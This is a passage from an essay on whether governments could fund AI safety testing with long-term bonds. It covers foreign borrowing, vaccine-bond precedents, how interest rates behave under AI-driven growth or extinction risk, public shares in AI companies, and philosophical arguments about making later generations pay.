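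Lawlor's most important point is that economic theory alone cannot show that a plan requires no sacrifice. Officials would have to find out which investments the bonds displaced and who would have used them.

### Borrowing from abroad

Rendall accepts that the burden might stay with the present generation if every country borrowed at once. He proposes that one leading state, or a small group of states, borrow from foreigners to pay for research into cheap clean technology. Like Lerner's Thomases, the foreign lenders give up resources now, and the borrowing country's later taxpayers repay them.

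A country that borrows at home may lose private investment in factories and laboratories. If it borrows abroad, it can keep that investment, and its later citizens inherit a debt along with the new technology. Philippe Darreau and François Pigalle, cited by Rendall, dispute this contrast. They argue that capital moves so freely between open economies that the loss of investment is spread around the world, and the borrowing country would bear only part of it whether it borrowed at home or abroad.

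Rendall thinks the United States is best placed to undertake an effort as large as the Apollo programme, which would cost more than $15 billion a year in today's money. If it refused, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland could act together, because they are strong in research, control their own currencies and have large foreign assets relative to what they owe. South Korea is another candidate, since its industrial policy already favours green exports.

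Foreign borrowing still burdens the borrowing country. The Congressional Research Service points out that later citizens may inherit as much private capital as before, but foreigners own part of it and receive part of its earnings. Later citizens therefore have less income than they would have had without the debt. This is acceptable for Rendall's purpose, because he wants later taxpayers to pay some of the cost.

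The lending countries may also lose investment. Rendall worries less about rich lenders than about poor countries that would have to compete for the same capital. He suggests that the leading state spend some of the money helping poor countries adopt clean technology.

His plan fits AI safety research well, because one country could start without waiting for a treaty. The United States already borrows heavily from abroad, and foreigners owned more than half of its privately held federal debt in 2009. But while clean technology spreads by itself once it becomes cheaper than coal or oil, developers may skip even a good, free safety test because it can delay a release. The leading state would therefore have to pay for the research and also persuade or require developers to use the results. It would gain a smaller commercial lead than a country that invented a cheap battery.

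### The vaccine bonds

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which began work in 2006, has used bonds to bring forward spending on a public good. It raises money for Gavi, an international partnership that supplies vaccines to poor countries. Britain, France and other donors sign legally binding pledges to pay IFFIm over many years, in some cases 20 or more. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, gives the proceeds to Gavi and repays the investors as the donors pay.

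Suppose donors promise $50 million a year for 20 years. At 4% interest, investors would lend about $680 million today against those payments. The donors pay $1 billion in total, so vaccinating children now instead of over two decades costs about $320 million in interest. That can be worth paying, because a vaccine delivered in 2040 cannot help a child who catches measles in 2027.

IFFIm's first bond, a five-year bond issued in November 2006, raised $1 billion. Its interest rate was only about 0.3 percentage points above what the American government paid. By the end of 2020, IFFIm had raised more than $6 billion. Investors accept low interest because they trust the governments behind the pledges. When rating agencies lost some confidence in France and Britain, they downgraded IFFIm's bonds as well.

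The vaccine bonds show that investors will lend against binding promises of future public money. They are much weaker evidence that unborn people can be made to pay, because most of the taxpayers who fund a 20-year pledge are already alive when their government signs it. A 300-year bond would depend on governments that do not exist yet.

### What a safety-testing bond would need

After reading Broome and Foley's paper, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, asked whether debt could finance other projects for the long-term future. The short post, *Is there anything like “green bonds” for x-risk mitigation?* ("x-risk" means existential risk), called the climate plan a win for every generation and set aside whether lenders would be repaid. Neither the post nor its only reply worked out a bond for AI safety, so the following sketch of one applies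 the climate and vaccine models.

If the benefits of safety testing begin within decades, a bond to fund it could run for 30 to 50 years rather than centuries. Many people who are unborn today would help repay it through their taxes. Investors already buy bonds of that length, and an established government could issue them without creating a new world bank.

The repayment schedule would matter as much as the term. Suppose a government borrows $10 billion for 40 years at 2% above inflation. If it pays interest every year, taxpayers pay $200 million a year, and for the first decades most of them are people alive today. Taxpayers in year 40 then repay the $10 billion. If the government instead lets the interest build up, nobody pays until year 40, when the bill is about $22 billion. This second schedule moves far more of the cost to later people, but it also gives a later government a strong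 temptation to default.

The bond would also need a source of income. Testing has no equivalent of a carbon tax, so governments could pledge general revenue, as IFFIm's donors do, or a share of taxes on AI companies. Revenue from AI taxes might grow if tested systems came into wide use, whereas carbon tax revenue falls as the tax succeeds in cutting emissions.

Calling the debt a safety bond would not by itself shift any cost to later generations. If a government sold $10 billion of safety bonds and borrowed $10 billion less for everything else, its total debt would be unchanged and later generations would owe nothing extra. A separate bond is useful mainly because it commits the money to testing, so a minister can't easily cut that funding from the next budget.

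Bondholders would have little reason to check whether the government spent the money well, since they would receive the same interest whether the tests were good or useless. If the tests were useless, later taxpayers would bear the loss, as in Buchanan's example, and they cannot inspect the work as it happens. The bond's terms would therefore need to require independent review and the publication of reusable methods, without details that would help attackers. Borrowing would make more sense for lasting methods than for routine tests of a single model.

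Maltais describes a bond that could add pressure by making the government pay bondholders more interest if it missed its target for emissions or clean-energy funding. For AI safety, the target could be a minimum sum for independent research or a deadline for publishing new methods. The number of tests would be a poor target because the government could meet it by running many easy ones. Later taxpayers would also have to pay for an earlier government's failure unless the extra interest fell due quickly.

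Maltais also considers committing later governments to start paying for climate protection themselves, with a financial penalty if they refuse. Such a commitment might help fund testing of AI systems that do not exist yet, but it could not pay for tests that developers need to run before releasing a system next year, so the government has to borrow now for those.

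## Would borrowing still make sense if AI transforms the economy?

A government that borrows for safety testing today doesn't know what kind of economy will repay the loan. The taxpayers of 2056 might be somewhat richer than people are now, many times richer, or dead. How heavy the debt is for them depends on how fast it grows compared with their economy. If the interest rate is *r*, the economy grows at *g* and nobody pays anything for *T* years, the debt changes relative to yearly output by this factor:

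((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))ᵀ

Suppose the government borrows 100 units for 30 years. All rates are adjusted for inflation. In the table's last two columns, 100 means the debt is as large relative to the economy as it was at the start.

| Interest rate | Debt after 30 years | Relative to an economy growing 2% a year | Relative to an economy growing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 181 | 100 | 42 |
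| 5% | 432 | 239 | 100 |

Relative to the size of the economy, the debt would shrink by more than half if the government borrowed at a low interest rate before a boom, but would more than double if it borrowed at a high rate and no boom came. Lenders who expect a boom will charge more interest, so the government can't count on getting the low rate.

### If growth stays ordinary

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that American output will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The economist Basil Halperin put the 30-year real (after-inflation) interest rate at 2.75% in March 2026, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

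If both rates lasted for 30 years, the debt would grow by about a third relative to the economy. A loan of $50 billion, about 0.16% of American output today, would grow to $113 billion, or 0.21% of output in 2056. Taxpayers could repay it all that year with about $2 of every $1,000 they earned. Most of those taxpayers are already alive, since workers aged 20 to 65 in 2056 will have been born between 1991 and 2036. The loan would move the cost mainly to today's children and young adults.

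The government's other debts are a greater obstacle. In CBO's February 2026 projections, federal debt rises from 101% of yearly output in 2026 to 120% in 2036, passing the record of 106% set after the Second World War. Borrowing $50 billion a year for testing over ten years would add a little over one percentage point to the 2036 figure.

### If growth speeds up

Suppose the government has borrowed at a fixed 2% and AI unexpectedly raises growth to 5%. Repayment becomes easy, because the economy is more than four times as large after 30 years. The lenders earn less than they could have, because they tied up their savings at 2% just before better opportunities appeared. Many of them would be people now saving for a pension, so some of the cost would stay with the present generation.

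Lenders who expected the boom would not accept an interest rate of 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base their argument on how people spread their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so savings become scarcer and the interest rate rises. In the simplest case, the market rate follows the Ramsey rule, the formula that governments use to choose a discount rate. If people discount the future by 1% a year simply because it is later, and η is 1, annual growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

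Chow and colleagues note that economists usually choose values equivalent to an η between 0.5 and 5. The table applies their formula to a loan from lenders who correctly expect 5% growth.

| η | Interest rate lenders ask for | Debt relative to the economy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 65 |
| 1 | 6% | 133 |
| 2 | 11% | 530 |

Growth that everyone foresees can leave taxpayers with a heavier debt than ordinary growth would, although they would be richer and miss each dollar less. Taxpayers can count on a gain only if lenders underestimated growth when the government borrowed.

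The length of the loan therefore matters a lot. Suppose growth is 2% for ten years and 5% for the next 20. If the government borrows at a fixed rate of 2% for 30 years, the debt's share of GDP falls to 56% of its starting level. If it borrows at 2% for ten years and then has to renew at 6%, that share rises to 121% of its starting level. A government that expects faster growth than its lenders do should borrow long-term at a fixed rate.

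Borrowing to fund AI safety research would also have to compete with AI companies for savings. Halperin suspects that these companies' borrowing is already pushing up interest rates, and mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion.

### If nobody survives

A lender who fears an ordinary default can charge more interest, lend to several borrowers or buy insurance. None of these protects her against human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) assumes that investors place no value on payments that arrive after extinction. Shares, land and gold would be equally useless to her then, so she could benefit from her money only by spending it beforehand.

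Chow and colleagues also argue that people who fear extinction save less, so governments and companies have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. The extra interest compensates lenders only if humanity survives.

At 2% interest, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years sells for about $55. If lenders see a 10% chance of extinction before then, the same bond is worth just under $50 to them, and its yearly return rises to about 2.4%. A government that borrows $100 on those terms owes $201 after 30 years instead of $181. If humanity survives, people alive then pay the extra $20 because lenders charged for the risk of extinction.

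Testing that reduced the danger should make borrowing cheaper. On the same reasoning, cutting the 30-year risk from 10% to 9% would lower interest rates by about 0.04 percentage points. Across the federal debt, that would eventually save taxpayers roughly $12 billion a year, at the expense of lenders. The saving depends on lenders having noticed the risk and believing that the tests reduced it.

The prospect of a disaster with survivors could instead lower interest rates. People who expect hard times want safe savings to live on, so they may accept a lower return on government bonds, but only if they trust the government to keep paying through the disaster.

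### What the bond market reveals

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared interest rates with professional forecasts from 89 countries, and used bursts of valuable patents to look for a causal effect. Both tests also supported the link. But the historical periods in the bond comparison overlap, so it has far fewer independent observations than data points, and none of the four countries has ever grown at anything like 30% a year.

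In the original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin says that by March 2026 the 30-year rate was at its highest in 20 to 25 years, though still within its historical range. He thinks investors are not confidently predicting growth of 10% or 30% any time soon. An expectation of 5% growth would be much harder to detect from interest rates, because inflation and central banks also move them.

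Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Rates on some long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had concluded that rapid growth or extinction was closer. The fall was concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

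In the study's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that bond prices cannot distinguish extinction from abundance because an investor has no use for a bond payment if she is dead or already has everything she wants. A fall in interest rates therefore doesn't show that investors feel safer.

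Other economists think good news about AI could lower rates for different reasons:

- AI might enrich people who own shares while most others, who rely on safe bonds, expect to have less. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls almost to zero.
- The gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want somewhere safe to put it.
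- Faster growth might raise tax revenue and make government bonds less risky.
- People who are unsure how AI will affect them might save more as a precaution.

Chow and colleagues allow two more exceptions to their argument about growth. Interest rates might not rise if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money as valuable as before. Neither exception affects their argument about extinction.

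The kind of model also seems to matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term rates rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that the developer keeps private.

Economists' estimates of the US natural rate, roughly the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in their four estimates over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total, so AI news does not seem to explain the rise. American central bankers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr expects it to raise the natural rate because companies will want to invest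 more, while Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks it will hold down inflation and leave room for lower rates.

A government can therefore still issue a 30-year safety bond without paying the very high rates that the simplest theory predicts for a boom or a likely catastrophe. The evidence is too mixed to say how long that will last.

### Will AI pay off the debt?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth only slightly. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, CBO's forecast includes an AI boost of 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. The Trump administration expects the economy to grow by 3% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%. Reuters journalists Lawder and Cowan note that the small AI boost weakens the administration's case for lower interest rates.

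A larger boost could change the outlook considerably. In one CBO projection, federal debt reaches 172% of yearly output by 2055. Kung and Paron calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, the debt would level off near 124%, even if interest rates eventually rose as much as growth. Faster growth would still help because it moves people into higher tax brackets, while spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

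The result also assumes that Congress keeps the extra revenue. Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

In *Will AI pay off the West's debts?*, Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the IMF, argues that rich countries shouldn't rely on being able to borrow against the wealth of later generations. He expects AI to shift income from workers to owners of capital, who are harder to tax because they have more political influence and can move their money abroad.

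Suppose, for illustration, that workers receive 70% of income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive the other 30% and pay 15%. If total income is 100, the government collects 25.5. AI then doubles total income to 200 and cuts the workers' share to half. At the same tax rates, the government collects 45, so its revenue has risen by 76% while total income has risen by 100%. Workers' income has risen by only 43%, and they have to help repay the old debt.

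In a later column in Arab News, *Will AI solve wealthy countries' debt woes?*, Rogoff adds that governments may spend any extra revenue. He thinks AI is more likely to worsen deficits before it improves them, because unemployment and military competition could force governments to spend more. *What AI windfall?* (Bahceli, 2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and other economists are less pessimistic. They think an AI boom would slow the growth of debt in rich countries, but that ageing populations would remain the main problem.

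Rogoff's argument is strongest against using AI as an excuse for large general deficits. A $50 billion loan for testing would be affordable even with ordinary growth, so the case for it doesn't depend on a boom.

### Taking a share of AI's profits

A government must repay an ordinary bond whether or not AI makes the country rich. It could instead issue a bond whose repayment depends on AI's success, as measured by economic growth. Suppose it borrows $10 billion for 30 years and promises to repay $10 billion if annual growth stays at 2%, or $40 billion if it reaches 5%. As a share of GDP, the repayment would be 55% of the original loan's share in the first case and 93% in the second. For an ordinary bond with 2% annual interest, all paid at the end, the figures would be 100% and 42%. The government would pay more on average, because investors want compensation for uncertainty, but taxpayers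 would pay the larger sum only if the economy had grown enough to afford it easily.

A public stake in AI companies would instead give the government a share of the profits, which it could use to repay an ordinary bond. The stake would bring in the most during a boom, when a fixed debt is already easy to repay, and the least when taxpayers needed help. But it would address Rogoff's tax problem, because the state would receive dividends even if most of the gains from AI went to shareholders.

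How the state gets the shares determines who pays for them. If it buys them at the market price, that price already includes the profits investors expect, so taxpayers gain only if profits exceed those expectations. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would instead make the leading AI companies hand over half their shares, so existing shareholders would bear the cost. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, warns that such a transfer could discourage founders and investors from building the companies whose profits the fund is meant to share.

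About seven in ten Americans supported a compulsory transfer of half the companies' stock in a June 2026 survey, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). That month, Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of AI shares. The administration has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel.

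Under a windfall-sharing commitment, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they pass some very high level. The company keeps its shares, and the promise costs it little unless profits reach that level. But the money would arrive long after the tests needed before an AI system's release. A government could borrow against the promise, as IFFIm borrows against donors' pledges to fund vaccines, but only if lenders could enforce the promise and thought such profits reasonably likely.

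Later generations benefit from a public fund only if earlier ones leave money in it. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has saved oil revenue since 1976, now holds $91 billion. It helps pay for the state budget and will give each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026, according to Schena. This spending benefits people alive now, but the remaining capital can support later residents. The Hoover Institution describes a less encouraging case, the Social Security Act of 1935, which was supposed to build up a large reserve for pensions. Within four years, Congress had largely switched to paying pensions out of current taxes.

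None of this guarantees any money for safety testing. Sanders's bill is meant to share AI's gains with the public and give the government some oversight of its dangers. Income from the government's existing shareholdings is not earmarked, and Schena sees no rule or programme directing income from AI shares towards repairing AI's harms. If a fund were meant to pay for testing, the law would need to reserve a fixed part of its money for that purpose, preferably one that did not shrink whenever a release was delayed.

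### Would a state shareholder want faster releases?

Suppose a company expects to make $2 billion a month in profit from a new model, and testers ask for two more months. The delay costs the company $4 billion. With a profits tax of 21%, the government loses about $0.8 billion. If it also owns half the company, it loses about $2.4 billion. Taxes already give the government a financial interest in a quick release, and owning half the company would roughly triple that interest.

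The state also has reasons to be more cautious than other shareholders. If a dangerous release disables hospitals or power stations, the government has to deal with the damage, while an ordinary shareholder can lose no more than her investment. A fund that owned shares in every leading AI company would also care less which of them released first. The voting shares and board seats in Sanders's bill could let the government insist on more testing.

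Politicians might also use those votes to win favours or protect jobs. The Hoover Institution therefore recommends independent managers and points to Canada's public pension fund, whose board invests without direct political control. But independence from politicians would not make the fund a good judge of safety, because managers told to earn the best return may dislike a two-month delay as much as any private investor does. So the officials who decide whether a system has passed its safety tests should not answer to the fund or depend on its dividends for their budget.

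## Is it fair to make later generations pay?

Even if a government can pass part of the cost of safety testing to later taxpayers, it might be wrong to do so. Rendall thinks that for clean-technology research, borrowing may be fairer than making the present generation pay for everything. His argument can be applied to AI with three premises:

1. Later people will benefit from the testing.
2. They will probably be richer than people are now.
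3. The present generation did not create the whole problem.

He concludes that later people should pay some of the cost. Each premise is a separate reason to charge them, so the conclusion could still hold if one were false.

### How well the argument fits AI

Rendall finds public debt easiest to defend when it funds something that benefits several generations. Testing that prevents a catastrophe meets this condition, as do methods that people will still use in 2070, but a routine check on a model that its developer will replace next year does not.

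The premise that later generations will be richer rests on the record since the Industrial Revolution, in which each generation has on the whole been richer than the last. Rendall asks why a richer generation shouldn't pay more, when richer people within one generation already do. Ferret Mas (2022), in *Central Banks and Climate Justice*, broadly agrees but notes that the philosopher Henry Shue thinks it unreasonable simply to assume that life will keep improving. Ferret Mas also admits that his argument is circular, because later people will be rich enough to pay for climate protection only if it works. He considers the circularity harmless, since the spending they would pay for also helps to make them rich.

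The same circle exists with AI. If testing helps AI go well, later generations may inherit both the debt that funded it and the wealth to repay it. But if a disaster happens anyway, the survivors will inherit the debt without that wealth.

Even if later generations are richer on average, the poor of 2070 may well be poorer than the rich of today, so a fair scheme would have to spare them. Ferret Mas relies on later governments to do this through progressive taxes. If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, a government that repaid the debt from taxes on wages would charge the wrong people.

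The premise about responsibility fits AI worst. Rendall notes that people discovered global heating only after they had organised their economies around fossil fuels, and Ferret Mas treats people who emitted greenhouse gases before 1990 as excusably ignorant of the harm. AI developers don't have that excuse. They test their systems for dangerous abilities because they suspect the systems may have them, and then decide to build the next one. Rendall compares climate debt to borrowing for a justified war, but AI risk is more like a war that an earlier generation chose to start, which later taxpayers have much less reason to help pay for.

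However, most people alive today have never built an AI system, and few had any say in whether one was built. The present generation's responsibility therefore falls mainly on certain companies, their investors and the governments that could have restrained them. This is a reason to charge those groups first, but it doesn't make every living taxpayer responsible. A country may also have to test systems built by companies elsewhere, which is much more like defending itself.

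### Better off than what?

In the example, testing is worth 200 units to generation C, compared with leaving the same AI untested. C might prefer to compare both outcomes with a world in which A never built the AI. In both of the table's invented cases, C pays 66.7 units, its share if each generation pays in proportion to its benefit.

| C's position compared with a world without the AI | Untested AI | Tested AI | Tested AI after C pays |
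|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is mostly useful to C | −50 | +150 | +83.3 |
| The AI is mostly dangerous to C | −250 | −50 | −116.7 |

Testing is worth 200 units to C in both rows. In the first row, C ends up better off and has little reason to object to paying. In the second, A has made C worse off and is asking C to help pay to reduce the damage. Whether it is fair to charge C therefore depends partly on whether A should have built the AI, and nobody yet knows which row is closer to the truth.

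### Four ways to divide the bill

Philosophers have proposed several principles for dividing such costs. The ability-to-pay row uses assumed incomes of 1,000 units for A, 1,500 for B and 2,500 for C.

| Principle | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary pays | 10 | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| Risk creator pays | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability to pay, in proportion to income | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Just savings | At least what justice requires of it | No fixed share | No fixed share |

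Under the **beneficiary pays** rule, each generation pays in proportion to what it gains. Everyone gets back three times what they pay, so nobody loses. The rule is less generous to A than Nash's bargaining rule, under which B would pay A 136.7 units for testing that cost 100.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that receiving a benefit does not create a debt unless a person has accepted it. In his example, neighbours take turns running a public entertainment system for their street, and someone who has enjoyed listening from her window doesn't owe them a day of her own time. Later generations cannot accept or refuse safety testing in advance, so Nozick's objection applies to them too. But protection from disaster isn't optional in the way entertainment is. Governments tax people for flood defences they never asked for, and few consider this unfair, because almost everyone needs the protection,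 whatever else they want.

In the climate debate, "beneficiary pays" usually means charging people who gained from past emissions. Ferret Mas cites Daniel Butt's view that people cannot condemn an injustice and keep what they gained from it. If one generation takes a reckless risk with AI and succeeds, a later generation may inherit the gains, and on Butt's view it could owe something even if it never asked for the risk to be taken. Ferret Mas is less sure, because a granddaughter who condemns her grandfather's crimes did not commit them.

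Under a **risk creator pays** rule, the AI version of the rule that polluters should pay, A pays all 100 units. This would also discourage A from building systems that are expensive to make safe. If B builds dangerous systems of its own, B pays to test those.

The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a duty to stop causing harm doesn't imply a duty to bear the entire cost of stopping. A poor country might have a duty not to build coal plants, for instance, while richer countries owe it the money for solar panels. This argument helps AI companies only if they have a comparably good excuse, and companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model are not poor.

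Ferret Mas offers another excuse. Suppose the present generation must emit 100 units of greenhouse gas to reach a fair standard of living, while its successors, with better technology, need 50, 10 and finally 1. He would not hold the present generation solely responsible for the 100 units it could not avoid. An earlier generation might likewise need riskier AI than its successors to develop a medicine, because it lacks the safety methods they will inherit. The excuse covers only risks that are necessary for a decent life, so it would not cover the risks of racing to release a slightly better office assistant.

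Under the **ability-to-pay** principle, richer generations pay more, whoever caused the problem. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf would use this principle alone for climate costs, partly to avoid charging poor people for emissions they needed to escape poverty. Ferret Mas objects that if two people are equally rich and only one has polluted, the polluter should pay more.

He and Caney therefore combine the two approaches. Polluters pay for harm they can reasonably answer for, and wealth determines who pays for the rest. In the AI example, suppose 60 units of testing deal with dangers A knowingly creates, and 40 with dangers from older technology or misuse that nobody could have foreseen. A pays the 60 plus a fifth of the 40, or 68 in total. B pays 12 and C pays 20. A then loses 38 units overall, so a fair division may be one that a selfish A would reject.

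In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how much each generation should save for the next. He proposed a "just savings" principle, the rule people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to and wanted all earlier generations to have followed it. Rawls thought this would require each generation to save until just institutions, such as fair courts and democratic government, were secure, though poor societies could save less than rich ones. After that, people would only have to maintain those institutions.

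On this principle, A must help pay for testing that prevents the collapse of those institutions, because it would have wanted its predecessors to do the same. But A has no duty to pay for testing that would only make a rich and just society richer. Rawls's principle doesn't specify exactly how much each generation should pay, and it would allow A to borrow as long as repayment did not undermine the institutions A must preserve. Shue thinks climate change has altered the question since Rawls wrote. Philosophers used to worry about asking too much of the present for the sake of richer descendants, but now they worry about leaving those descendants much worse off. A serious danger from AI changes the question in the same way.

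### Is it extortion?

Gardiner (2017) argues in *The threat of intergenerational extortion* that some proposals to make later people pay for climate protection amount to extortion. According to Ferret Mas's reconstruction, these proposals rest on the claim that each generation will act only as far as it benefits. Later people are the most vulnerable and gain the most from action, so, the argument goes, the present generation will do too little for them unless they compensate it. Gardiner objects that the people who create the danger are then charging its victims for protection.

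Gardiner first makes the charge against a proposal for payments between countries. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, reports that the American lawyers Eric Posner and David Weisbach would accept payments from poor countries to rich ones if the rich would not otherwise sign a good climate treaty. Bangladesh might then have to pay the United States to stop making Bangladesh's floods worse. Most people find that outrageous, and Gardiner sees the same structure when the victims are later generations instead of people in other countries.

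His objection still holds if later people are richer, just as collecting protection money is still extortion when the shopkeepers are rich. The full title of his paper mentions a climate mafia "masquerading as an intergenerational Robin Hood", and he warns that fairer distribution and greater welfare can do only a limited amount to justify a threat.

Ferret Mas replies that an extortionist has to communicate with the victim. A shopkeeper hears the threat and decides whether to pay, but nobody can threaten people who do not exist yet. Gardiner doubts this and suggests that it may be enough if the reasoning is so close to an extortionist's that people alive today should recoil from it. Besides, generations overlap, so a 20-year-old can hear an older politician say that there will be no testing unless the young agree to pay for it later.

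Whether the charge is fair also depends on who is asking later generations to pay. Ferret Mas imagines a generation that has stopped polluting but must still remove carbon that its ancestors left in the air. If it borrows from its successors to pay for the removal, it is not demanding money to stop its own misconduct. A country with no AI developers would be in a similar position if it borrowed to test foreign systems.

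Governments could avoid making a threat by requiring the tests first and only then deciding how to spread the bill, so that nobody's safety depends on whether later people pay. A government that refuses to require the tests until it has found a way to charge later taxpayers is using the danger to those taxpayers as leverage. Requiring the tests first answers much of the extortion charge, but Gardiner also thinks the present generation may simply be stealing from people who cannot resist. And he fears that if governments shift costs to later generations for one good cause, they will do it again for worse ones.

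### The injustice that remains

Broome and Foley concede much of this, since they propose compensation for practical reasons and not because polluters have a right to it. If someone unjustly harms you every day until you pay him to stop, the payment makes you both better off, but he has still wronged you.

Paying may not end the harm either. Ferret Mas describes an example by the philosopher Paul Kelleher in which Brittany pays her officemate Tyler to smoke less. She would pay $10 to stop his fifth cigarette of the day, and he would give it up for $4. As he cuts down, each further cigarette matters more to him and less to her. They stop making deals when he is down to two a day. In a similar bargain over AI, C would pay for testing only until the next test cost A more than C would offer, and A would go on exposing C to the remaining danger.

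Broome and Foley distinguish injustice from inequality. If smog from a poorer island harms people on a richer one, it makes the two islands more equal but is still an injustice. Similarly, a careless generation can wrong its descendants even if they are richer. They also think that most of the present generation's gain from controlling climate change should go to poor people and to those who have emitted little. A comparable rule for AI would give most of the present generation's gain from testing to poor people, and little to the companies that created the danger.

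Bernstein thinks a carefully designed climate bank could satisfy Rawls's demands for justice. She also thinks Broome's case for appealing to self-interest is incomplete. He shows that moral appeals alone will not solve climate change, but she argues that they might still be necessary alongside other measures.

### What does the present owe?

Rendall rejects the picture of a bargain. The present generation can take what it wants without threatening or bribing anyone. Taking on debt is unjust only if that generation then leaves too little behind, so critics of debt first have to say how much it should leave. People could always save more for their descendants, yet few would call every failure to do so an injustice. The economist James Tobin made a similar point in 1965, when he asked why critics blamed debt alone instead of looking at everything a generation leaves to its successors.

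Suppose A planned to leave C 1,000 units of capital but owes it only 800. If A uses 70 of those units to pay for testing, C receives 930 plus the protection, and A has taken nothing that C was entitled to. If A owed the full 1,000, it is 70 units short. A could reply that the testing is worth 200 units to C, which more than covers the shortfall, but only if protection from A's own systems counts as a gift. It does not, because A created the risk, just as a construction company does not do a neighbour a favour by inspecting some of the cables on a crane that could fall on his house.

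Rendall holds that people must avoid impoverishing their descendants but need not make rich descendants richer. This standard works well for clean technology, where much of the danger comes from an economy that the present generation inherited. With AI, the present generation also has a duty not to create new dangers recklessly, and leaving its descendants many roads and factories does not cancel that duty. Rendall's argument therefore justifies borrowing to pay for protection against dangers the present generation did not choose, and for safety research beyond what it already owed. The argument is much weaker for borrowing to pay for tests that a careful developer would have run before releasing its own product.

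### The taxpayer nobody asked

James Buchanan, who had argued that public debt burdens later taxpayers, also complained that nobody consults them. Rendall answers that every generation leaves its successors some burdens along with many benefits, and those successors can't consent. He asks whether someone could justify the debt to later people on impartial grounds, a test he takes from Parfit and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He prefers this to asking whether they would agree to the debt, because selfish people might refuse even a fair share.

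Repaying the earlier $50 billion loan would take about $2 of every $1,000 a taxpayer earns in 2056. The government could justify this to her by pointing to safety methods that still protect her and to the share that people paid in the 2020s. That would be harder if the money had gone on testing products that were since forgotten, or if earlier taxpayers had borrowed for testing so that they could cut their own taxes. She might also accept one such loan but object to the tenth. Her government has to repay the debt whether or not she agrees, and the people who borrow can't ask her, so they have to judge honestly whether the loan could be justified to her.

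A loan could leave later generations some choice. Ferret Mas proposes that central banks create money to buy climate bonds and hold them, so that later people could cancel the debt if they turned out to be poor. Cancelling would probably raise inflation and slow growth. He would attach conditions to stop a rich generation from cancelling just because it preferred not to pay. He would also have the central bank buy the remaining privately held bonds at the market price before a cancellation, so that investors did not demand extra interest for the risk. The option to cancel would protect later people if they are poorer than forecast, though it is not the same as consent.

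### When the number of people changes

The promise that nobody will have to make a sacrifice is easy to understand if the same people exist whatever the government does. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in a response that appeared with the 2022 version of Broome and Foley's proposal, objects that climate policy will change who lives later and how many people do. The usual definition of a Pareto improvement then no longer applies.

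Broome and Foley had anticipated the problem. They call a situation inefficient if some existing people could become better off, without making any others worse off, while the resources left for the future were at least as good as before. Arrhenius asks what "at least as good" means. If it refers to total resources, a legacy of 1,000 units counts as equally good whether 10 people share it or 50, although each person gets 100 units in the first case and only 20 in the second. With a large enough population, everyone could be miserable, and it would be odd to say that nobody had suffered.

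Resources per person would be a poor measure of how AI safety research affects later generations. If a catastrophe killed nine people in ten and destroyed half of the world's capital, each survivor would have five times as much capital. On that measure, testing that prevented the catastrophe would leave later people worse off. A third option is to ask whether everyone would have enough for a good life, but someone has to decide what counts as enough and how to compare a few very good lives with many adequate ones. Arrhenius adds that philosophers have found paradoxes in every attempt to rank populations of different sizes. He concludes that Broome and Foley need the moral argument they had hoped to avoid.

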